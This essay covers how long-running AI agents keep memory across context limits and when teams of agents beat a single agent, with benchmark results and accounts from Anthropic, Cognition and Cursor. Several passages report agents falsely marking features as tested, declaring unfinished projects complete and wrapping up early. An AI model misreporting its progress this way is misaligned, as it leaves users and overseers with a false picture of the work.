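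With compaction after every action, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 4.6 points higher with compaction than with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.3 points lower.

This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need to see its whole history at each step, but weaker evidence about work that lasts for days. With the full history, the median task on these two benchmarks reached only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, a small part of either model's context window. In a software repair, the half-edited code also stays on disk, so an agent that forgets what it did can check the files. Belcak and colleagues describe a task where compaction must fail. A tool reports one coin toss after another, and the agent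 later has to name the result of a particular toss, but no short summary can hold all the results.

Conversations are more like the coin tosses than software repairs are, because the user's earlier wishes may be recorded only in the conversation. Compaction also did little harm on τ²-bench, one of the six benchmarks, which consists of conversations with a simulated customer. In *FronTalk* (2026), a model builds a website over many turns of feedback. Limiting Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, to a short context could improve its work in the conversation, but it still did significantly worse than on the single-turn version of the task.

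### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also keep its memory in files. It writes a note with one action and reads it back with another, so the note survives any number of compactions word for word. MemGPT (2023), an early version of this idea, treated the context window like a computer's working memory and moved text between it and a larger store.

In Anthropic's example, Claude played Pokémon for thousands of steps, keeping maps of the places it had explored, tallies of its training and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. When the harness cleared Claude's context, Claude read the notes and continued where it had left off.

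Notes lose whatever the agent didn't think to write down. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, measures this loss directly. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. In the other setup, the harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with its own notes and 99.9% with the other setup, which was also cheaper.

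The notes carefully recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans in a dense shorthand that the model had invented. Some of the reasoning behind them must have been useful later but was left out. The alternative changed both what reasoning was preserved and how the history was shortened, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

An agent can also keep its full history and search it. The harness described on the software blog Irrational Exuberance saves the old context after each compaction as a file that the agent can consult. OpenAI introduced a similar feature with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes across context windows, and the earlier windows remain searchable in case the notes missed a requirement or a test result. An agent with such a record could also answer the question about the coin tosses.

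Searching a long document can work better than reading all of it. When Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files and let the models read selected passages, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than with the full text on all seven benchmarks, by up to 31 points. Opus 4.5's results ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher. The researchers plotted how much text an agent went through on two of the benchmarks, and the amount mostly didn't grow in proportion to the length of the documents.

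Those tests gave the agent a question, however, so it knew what to look for. An agent that has forgotten the 1987 memo has no reason to search for it. One way round this is to search on the agent's behalf. The harness of Junior, an agent at the software company Sentry, searches a shared store of memories and adds the matches to every prompt. Sentry's co-founder, David Cramer, finds that this makes Junior noticeably more efficient with tokens (Wroblewski, 2026, *Crazy Agent Scale*). But poor matches can fill the context window with the kind of distracting text that lowered accuracy in Chroma's tests.

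### One task across three sessions

A more drastic approach is to clear the context window and start a new session with only the information in the files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how the company used this method to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai.

With compaction alone, Opus 4.5 failed at such projects in two ways, each a failure to pass on the state of the work to the next session. It tried to build everything at once, ran out of context in the middle of a feature and had to guess in the next session what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, it would see in a new session that much of the site worked and declare the job finished.

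In Anthropic's solution, the first session is only for setup. The agent expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marks them all as failing. It also writes a script to start the website, creates a progress file, and saves everything in Git, which stores each version of the code with a message about it.

The second session starts with an empty context window. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent Git messages, then starts the site and tests that the basics work. After these checks, it chooses one unfinished feature, such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation". It writes the code and tries the button in a browser, as a user would. If the test succeeds, the agent marks the feature as passing, which is the only change it may make to the list. It then saves the code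 in Git and summarises its work in the progress file.

The third session begins the same way. If its opening test shows that conversations vanish when the user reloads the page, the agent fixes this before adding anything, because building a new feature on top of the fault would make the problem worse. The table follows Anthropic's procedure, but its details are invented.

| End of session | Feature list | Progress file | Git history |
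|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 features, none passing | "Nothing built yet. Run the script to start the site." | Starting files |
| 2 | 1 passing | "New chat button works in the browser. Next: the sidebar." | "Add new chat button" |
| 3 | 2 passing | "Chats vanished on reload. Saving them in the browser failed with long chats. Moved them to the database, which works." | "Store chats in database"; "Add sidebar" |

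The start-up script and the list of requirements hold facts, the pass/fail marks hold the state of the work, and the last entry in the progress file holds a lesson. Without that entry, the fourth session might try to simplify the site by saving chats in the browser again. Prabaker and Wilson now recommend a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug appeared, what the fix was and whether it worked, and a project description that the agent keeps up to date.

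The record can also be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Testing in a browser helped a great deal, but the agent's tools couldn't detect the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used these boxes had more bugs. A false "passing" mark does more harm than a missing one, because no later session has a reason to check that feature again. The plan can be wrong too. In the talk, Wilson said that the long feature list could force later sessions to carry out the first session's design mistakes.

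How much the method helps is unclear. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic published no completion rates and no measured comparison with simpler methods. The method also takes time. Coding sessions in a similar program last 5 to 15 minutes each, according to its description on PyPI, a library of Python software. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours.

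### Compaction or a fresh start?

Fresh sessions were partly a workaround for one model's behavior. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, which is known as "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because the same conversation continued. Starting a fresh session did, but it required a more complicated harness and more tokens, and the new session depended entirely on the handover.

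Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. (Prabaker remembered the change coming one model later, with Opus 4.6.) The newer harness still used files to pass specifications and test results between its agents. Stronger models seem to need fewer fresh starts, but so far they still need written records.

Some developers replace an agent before compaction becomes necessary. Clement Pang, who built a system called Intent for running many agents, described how at an event in November 2026. A new agent starts while the old one is still running, the two exchange what they know, and the old one stops. The new agent can ask questions, which it couldn't do with a file, but only about gaps it has noticed, and the old agent answers when its context window is fullest. After the old agent stops, anything it didn't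 pass on is lost unless the harness has kept the transcript. Wroblewski's notes present this as a practical tip, without measurements.

Forgetting can even be useful. Pang found that code reviewers who hadn't seen the discussion behind a design regularly noticed an option the original agent hadn't considered. A fresh session also removes past errors that can lead a model to make new ones. These benefits depend on a selective handover, because an agent that receives the entire old discussion also inherits its blind spots.

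### Learning from failed attempts

Lessons are the hardest of the three to record because an agent that fails in a single session can't easily tell whether its method was bad or it was unlucky. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns across many sessions, including recurring mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the old one intact. Developers can review the changes before they take effect.

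How much an agent gains from such a store depends on the model. Anthropic had two models play Slay the Spire, a card game in which players usually lose many times before they win. Access to persistent files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Both models could write down anything, so the difference probably lies in what each recorded and how well it used those notes afterwards.

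### From the next session to another agent

Anthropic calls the first session of its website project an "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but according to a footnote they differ only in their opening prompt. A session that hands work to its successor is already sending a message to another agent. Whether the handoff is between sessions or between agents, the sender has seen a long history h and the receiver gets only a short message σ(h). A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Like an agent writing its progress file, it must decide what a reader who has seen none of the work will need.

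When the reader is a colleague rather than a successor, notes may be harder to understand and messages may be out of date. GPT-6 Astra's notes on one of the ARC games include the entry "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which worked for the model that wrote it but might mean nothing to a different one. A successor starts after its predecessor has stopped, but colleagues keep working after they send a message. By the time an agent reads that the sidebar is finished, another agent may have rewritten it.

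## When do several agents do better than one?

A group of agents can do better than a single agent by attempting the same task several times, working on different parts at once, or reading more than fits in one context window. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each approach can help and how many tokens and messages it requires.

### Several attempts at one task

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and k agents try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

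1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 30% success rate fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so five such agents produce at least one correct result about 83% of the time.

The group benefits only if it can tell which result is correct, for example by using a good verifier such as a program that checks proofs. Without a verifier, picking a result at random brings the success rate back to 30%, and a majority vote can lower it further. Suppose five agents vote on whether a rain gauge is faulty. The majority is right 68% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 30% of the time, because the more common answer is then usually wrong.

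Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same tasks. Extra copies of GPT-5 would probably not have solved the METR tasks that it failed on every run. In the extreme case, an agent with a 30% success rate always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, so five copies do no better than one.

A single agent could also reach the same 83% by making the five attempts one after another, starting each with an empty context window. The group's only advantage here is that it finishes sooner.

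### Dividing the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most time a group can save by sharing out a task. If a share f of the work divides evenly among n agents and one agent has to do the rest, the group is faster than a single agent by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided among 16 agents, the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.056), or 6.4. Adding more agents could never make the project more than ten times faster, because the other 10% of the work would still take just as long.

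The formula leaves out coordination. Suppose briefing each agent and merging its results adds work equal to 0.5% of the original job. The speed-up is then 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.005n), which peaks at about 4.3 with 13 agents. With 40 agents it falls to 3.1, so adding 27 agents to the first 13 slows the project down.

The share of work that agents can divide among themselves differs widely, even within one project. Forty agents could collect the histories of 600 weather stations almost independently, but they couldn't divide the corrections in the same way, because correcting each station depends on neighbouring stations that have already been corrected.

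### Reading more than one agent can

Ten subagents, each with a 200,000-token context window, can read two million tokens between them. If each reports back in 2,000 tokens, the agent that started them reads only 20,000. This works well when each subagent can judge its own part of the material without seeing the rest.

Splitting a task among agents works badly when the answer depends on how the parts combine. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an extreme example. Three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum is odd. An agent can't infer anything about the answer until it knows all three digits, so an agent that reported only facts that looked relevant would have no reason to mention its own. The change of rain gauges in 1987 is a milder case, because a jump in one station's readings looks like a local fault until someone compares them with readings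 from the other stations.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents that all receive the same material can't add any information by exchanging messages. Discussion might still improve their answers, because a model doesn't get everything out of a text on the first try. But the discussion is then only a way to use more computation, and should be compared with methods that use less, such as letting one agent think for longer.

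### What messages cost

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of its size. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts this into tokens for a debate in which K agents answer, read one another's latest answers and answer again, for T rounds in total. The debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers from a single agent, where r is the share of the tokens in one such call that the answer itself takes up. The first term covers the calls and the second covers reading the other agents' messages. If r is one half, five agents with two rounds cost as much as 20 separate answers, and ten agents cost as much as 65. A fair test of the five-agent debate would compare it with a vote among 20 answers.

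Messages can also spread errors. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's models, each round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

The same formula applies to an agent that reconsiders its own steps, except that here the agent reconsiders after hearing from its colleagues. Discussion helps only while p is below a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the limit is 75%. A group that starts at 60% then rises to 66%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Real agents are presumably harder to mislead when most of their colleagues are right, and the model doesn't include this effect. Still, it is a reason to expect the same discussion to help weak agents more than strong ones.

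### An experiment with 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested how these gains and drawbacks balance out. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the five architectures (single, independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All had the same tools and instructions. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

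The changes in the table are percentages of the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, the single agent averaged 34.9% and the centralised teams averaged 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
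| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Records of the runs suggest why finance and Minecraft had such different results. When asked about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then looked at company filings, without examining anything in depth. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. None of them needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

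To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. A third did the crafting. The team had created the first two jobs to give every agent something to do, and dividing the work this way required extra messages between them.

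Decentralised teams, whose agents debate as equals, did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all the benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but results varied too widely for that average to predict the result on any particular task.

In a separate test with up to nine agents, adding agents kept improving results for the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash up to seven agents, but stopped helping the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier. Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within centralised teams. In all three model families, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. This counts against the common practice of using cheaper models for the subagents, although the test covered only web research.

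### How firm are these results?

Kim and colleagues regard it as their most robust finding that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. They estimate that it stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. On the last two benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. We would expect something similar from the simple model of discussion above.

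The exact threshold is much less certain. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one regression coefficient (0.040, for the number of agents) by another (0.236, for how the benefit shrinks as the single agent improves). The confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero or several times larger. Some benchmark results also don't fit the threshold. Decentralised teams gained on office tasks even though the single agent already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks even though it scored only 34.4%.

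The statistics behind the finding have a further problem. The two tests that Kim and colleagues cite as confirmation (p = 0.004 and p = 0.018) concern the single agent's score taken alone. Its coefficient is positive, which means that configurations score higher on tasks that a single agent also does well. Falling returns depend on a different term, which multiplies that score by the number of agents. Kim and colleagues call that term only "suggestive" after correcting for the number of terms tested. Falling returns remain plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

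The full regression explains about 37% of the variation among configurations held out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures that Kim and colleagues included added very little. The full regression picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on ability alone. However, those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the fitted ones, and predicting scores on a benchmark not used in the fitting was much harder.

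The reported error amplification, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones, is easy to misread. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. In the regression, the error figure was not significant on its own (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), but it was significant in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022). An orchestrator that checks reports probably catches errors, since centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, but the difference in results is much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4.

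The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a centralised team about 28, which left roughly 670 reasoning tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. With budgets this small, messages between agents use up tokens needed for reasoning. The agents also rarely run out of room in a single context window, which is the problem that separate windows solve, so the experiment is a poor guide to projects that last for days. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on each of the last two benchmarks.

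### Anthropic's research system

The best-known evidence for teams comes from a system with far larger budgets. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this system, which runs Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans how to research the user's question and saves the plan to a file in case its context window overflows. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and each runs its own searches and returns its findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs another round of research. When it has enough findings, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

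On an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one company at a time and failed, while the team split the companies among its subagents and found the answers.

Early versions wasted much of this capacity. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent's instructions amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then required every assignment to include a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear limits. They also added rules for matching effort to the task, from one agent making 3 to 10 tool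 calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

Anthropic reports that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent typically would, so the 90.2% gain reflects both the team structure and the extra tokens.

Anthropic attributes the success of teams mostly to their ability to put enough tokens into a hard question. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. This is a correlation on a different test, so we can't tell from it how much of the 90.2% came from tokens. Even if nearly all of it did, the team might still be necessary, because a single agent might not have used the same tokens well. With four times the budget, it would have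 filled its context window with hundreds of company pages, most of them irrelevant to the company it was looking up at the time.

### One agent with the same budget

Researchers have tried to answer this by giving single agents and teams equal resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well as the teams or better. The exception was when the model's ability to use its context had declined past a certain point, which is also when Anthropic's explanation would suggest that teams should do better.

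Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked what nine published studies had compared their teams of agents with. Many used a single answer from one model, which takes far less compute than a team. Of 123 team results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated sampling from one model. In each of the eight studies with a sampled or budget-matched comparison, the teams did worse on average, and the overall mean difference was −4.2 percentage points.

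An experiment by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine studies, is especially good at separating the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%, so the discussion lost some of the gain from having five answers.

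These tests mostly gave every agent the same question and the same material, so messages between agents couldn't add information. Discussion should be more useful when the evidence is split up, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an open model, agents that each saw different clues and had to pool them to choose among four options scored worse than random guessing. Agents have to recognise which clues matter to the others and pass them on, which this model evidently couldn't do.

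Exam-style questions are also very different from large projects. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents on work closer to real projects: building whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, a main agent with parallel subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a single agent, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks.

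Zhang then looked for the source of that larger gain and found that most of it did not require a team. In one benchmark, agents had to reproduce a program and could run a finished copy of it. Adding one sentence to a single GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions, telling it to examine that copy first, recovered most of the gain at a fraction of the cost. In long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its history. Teams did produce more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which was closer to the original programmers' code.

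Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found a similar balance with the newer GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench. Vals AI, which evaluates models, ran each one alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI recommends considering higher reasoning effort for a single agent before paying for a team.

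### Cognition's objection

Companies that build agents have argued over this question since 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objected more to the fragility of teams than to their cost. He imagined two subagents that have to copy Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, the other builds a bird that moves quite differently from the original, and a third agent then has to combine the results of these misunderstandings.

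Giving both subagents the full instructions doesn't solve the problem, because instructions never cover everything. Each agent makes its own choices about style and behaviour as it writes, and neither can see the other's choices. Yan drew two principles from this: agents should share their full histories, and every action carries implicit decisions that may conflict with those of other agents. A single agent satisfies both automatically. He recommended using a separate model to summarise the history when the work is too long for the agent's context window.

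Yan's argument is about agents that write, but Anthropic's research system only reads, so two subagents that look up different companies can't make conflicting design decisions. Anthropic published its account of that system a day after Yan's article and also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. The two companies disagreed much less than the title of Yan's article suggested.

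Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was using several kinds of team. His main condition was that a single agent should still do the writing while others advise. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when the reviewer has seen none of the earlier work. It then has to reason from the code itself, with a short context, and may question an instruction that the first agent simply followed.

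This result limits his earlier principle of sharing full histories. When two agents build parts that have to fit together, each needs to know what the other has decided, but for a reviewer that knowledge is partly a handicap. The bug counts are encouraging, though Yan gives no comparison with a single agent that clears its context and rereads its own code. Zhang's experiments suggest that much of the benefit might survive without a second agent. (By then the difference is mostly one of naming.)

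Another arrangement lets the working model consult a second model when it is stuck. This worked well when Claude and GPT models advised each other, but less well when the working model was much weaker than its adviser, because the weaker model couldn't tell when it needed help. Cognition also lets a manager agent split a larger project among several Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions and to assume that the other agents had the same information they did. Yan still considers unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction". He points out that impressive demonstrations, such as groups of agents building a C compiler, have a simple test of success that most commercial software lacks.

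### Folding teams back into one agent

Anthropic has become more cautious about teams. Its *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. It recommends them when irrelevant material is filling the context window, when parts of a task can run in parallel, or when agents need different tools or instructions. Anthropic describes the main benefit of parallel work as thoroughness rather than speed. Teams do so much more computation that they often take longer overall than a single agent.

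The guide also warns against dividing work by role. In one experiment, Anthropic assigned planning, programming, testing and reviewing to separate agents, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. An agent that writes a feature already has the context to decide what its tests should cover, and a separate testing agent would need that context explained again. Anthropic recommends splitting a project where the parts need different information, such as research on Asian and European markets, or where two components have an interface that is already fixed. It makes an exception for agents that only run tests against clear criteria, since they don't need information about how the code was written.

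Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) goes further and explains how to merge existing subagents into one loop. Anthropic's staff had seen companies give each department its own subagent until the system resembled the organisation chart. They recommend a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when needed, and a search function for finding the right tool. In several comparisons at customers, this design often produced better work than a team of agents or one very long prompt, and was frequently cheaper and faster. According to Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade article *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* ("Anthropic advises against the uncontrolled growth of subagents"), one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system.

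The customers are unnamed and presumably came to Anthropic because their systems weren't working well. The comparisons therefore show that many companies had built too many agents, but they are weak evidence about well-designed teams. Anthropic still recommends subagents when tasks can run in parallel, when a context window is so full that performance measurably drops, and when an agent confuses its tools or has conflicting instructions.

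In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (2024), Neubig argued that developers could replace many teams of specialists with one agent that uses a single general model, one set of actions and one way of prompting. He considered models such as GPT-4o and Claude already broad enough for most of this work. As a working prototype, he offered the CodeActAgent from All Hands AI, the group behind the open-source project OpenHands.

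### Do stronger models make teams unnecessary?

Better models have weakened several reasons for using a team. Zhang found that subagents helped GPT-6.1 Sol less than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol because the newer model checked more of its own work when it worked alone. Anthropic observes that orchestrators such as Claude Opus 4.5 increasingly judge subagents' results without a separate checker, and that compaction lets one agent work for longer. Tool search can cut the tokens an agent spends on tool descriptions by up to 85%, so having many tools is no longer a strong reason to split them among specialists.

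But the same progress makes teams work better. In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn to work well together without special effort, as they got better at communicating with people. By 2026, he reported that models had become much better at judging the limits of their own context and summarising what others needed to know. They still didn't pass discoveries on to other agents unless someone designed the system to make them.

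People also give stronger agents larger tasks. If a model's success rate on a week-long project rises from 30% to 90%, a team can add little on that project. But a project ten times as long may now be worth attempting, and the single agent's success rate on it may again be only 30%. Zhang's larger gains on hard tasks fit this pattern. A team can also save time, even when a single agent would succeed. One agent working on a month-long job would have to take the steps one after another, while a group could finish the divisible parts sooner, within the limit set by Amdahl's law.

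OpenHands has moved in this direction too. In April 2026 its blog, which had carried Neubig's defence of single agents, published a guest article on coordinating several. Geng (2026) argues in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* that agents have become very good at isolated repairs, but that a single agent struggles to work accurately and quickly when it has to build a whole software library or reproduce a research paper. Such jobs have dozens of interdependent parts. Her system, CAID, gives agents separate working copies of the code so that several can write at once, then uses Git merges and tests to combine their work.

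## How do agents share out a large software project?

Most teams of agents keep their code in Git, as programmers who work together usually do. Each member has a separate copy of the project, saves changes to it as "commits" and merges them into a main version. If two members have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to decide what the merged code should be. When developers design the team, they have to settle who should write which part, who needs to hear about a change, and when the program is finished, because Git can't be used to determine these things.

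### Five coordination patterns

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five designs, which differ in who holds the plan, how information flows and what ends the work.

| Pattern | Who holds the plan | How information flows | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | The generator, working to set criteria | A draft goes to the verifier, and objections come back | The verifier accepts the draft, or the agents reach a maximum number of rounds |
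| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator | Briefs go out, and short reports come back | The orchestrator combines the reports |
| Agent team | A coordinator has the list of tasks, and each worker plans its own | Workers take tasks from a shared queue and say when they finish | The coordinator has collected and tested all the parts |
| Message bus | Nobody | Agents publish events, and a router sends each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic | The last agent in a chain acts on the event |
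| Shared state | Nobody | Agents read and write one common store | A time limit, a lack of new findings, or an agent whose job is to call a stop |

Anthropic warns that if developers only ask a verifier whether the output is good, it will approve whatever the generator produces. The two can also keep looping without progress when the generator can't fix the problems the verifier flags, so there is a limit on the number of rounds.

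With an orchestrator, everything the subagents learn has to pass through one agent. Suppose one subagent reviews a program's security and another reviews its overall design. If the security reviewer finds a flaw in the login system that also affects the design, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and tell the design reviewer. Important details often get lost after several such handoffs.

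Unlike subagents, the members of an agent team each work on many tasks and get to know their part of the project. Anthropic's example is moving a large codebase to a new framework, with one member for each service. If the services turn out to depend on each other, two members can make incompatible changes without either knowing.

A message bus suits work that nobody can plan in advance, such as responding to security alerts. One agent sorts the alerts, and specialist agents investigate the kinds they subscribe to. But if the router drops an alert, it goes unanswered without causing a crash.

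With shared state, every agent can see a finding as soon as another writes it down, and the others can continue if one fails. But two agents may keep responding to each other's notes, using up tokens without making progress.

Anthropic advises most developers to start with an orchestrator and subagents. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started with something close to shared state.

### Cursor's browser

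Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, wanted to find out how large a project agents could manage, so he had them build a web browser. Public standards describe in detail what a browser must do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and often stopped to declare success.

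Lin then tried a group of agents with equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait until it released the lock. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it.

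Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so by Amdahl's law, if each agent needs it for a share s of its working time, the group can't do the work of more than 1/s agents. If locking was the only problem, the agents must have held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time on each task.

Lin replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, a technique from databases. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The agent then had to read the new version and try again. This was simpler and more robust than locking, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks. Since nobody was in charge, the work could go on for a long time without progress.

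In the next design, a planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Separating these roles solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next round. Cursor therefore gave the planning to the executor and let it run continuously. The executor now had to plan, explore, hand out tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the project was finished. It started to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was complete when it wasn't.

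In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and communicates with no one until it has finished. It then writes a handoff to the planner that created the task, including any concerns and discoveries, so that the planner can adjust the plan. (Lin's first article still mentions a judge at the end of each cycle, but his later description of the final design has none.)

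Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. It stopped requiring every commit to be correct, since one small error could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to repair it and got in each other's way. Errors kept appearing after the change, but other agents soon fixed them, and Lin found that the error rate stayed small and steady.

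The system ran for about a week without intervention and wrote over a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine. Most commits caused no conflicts because the planners had divided the work so that tasks rarely overlapped. In the part Lin demonstrated, nine planners were dividing up the browser's styling system, with 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished.

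### Did the browser work?

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, FastRender, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile it and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either. embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never compiled at all, but 100 commits are too few to show that. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, they are six minutes' work, and Cursor had deliberately allowed temporary errors. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a separate release version, in which an agent regularly fixes whatever is broken, but Cursor had published its code without one.

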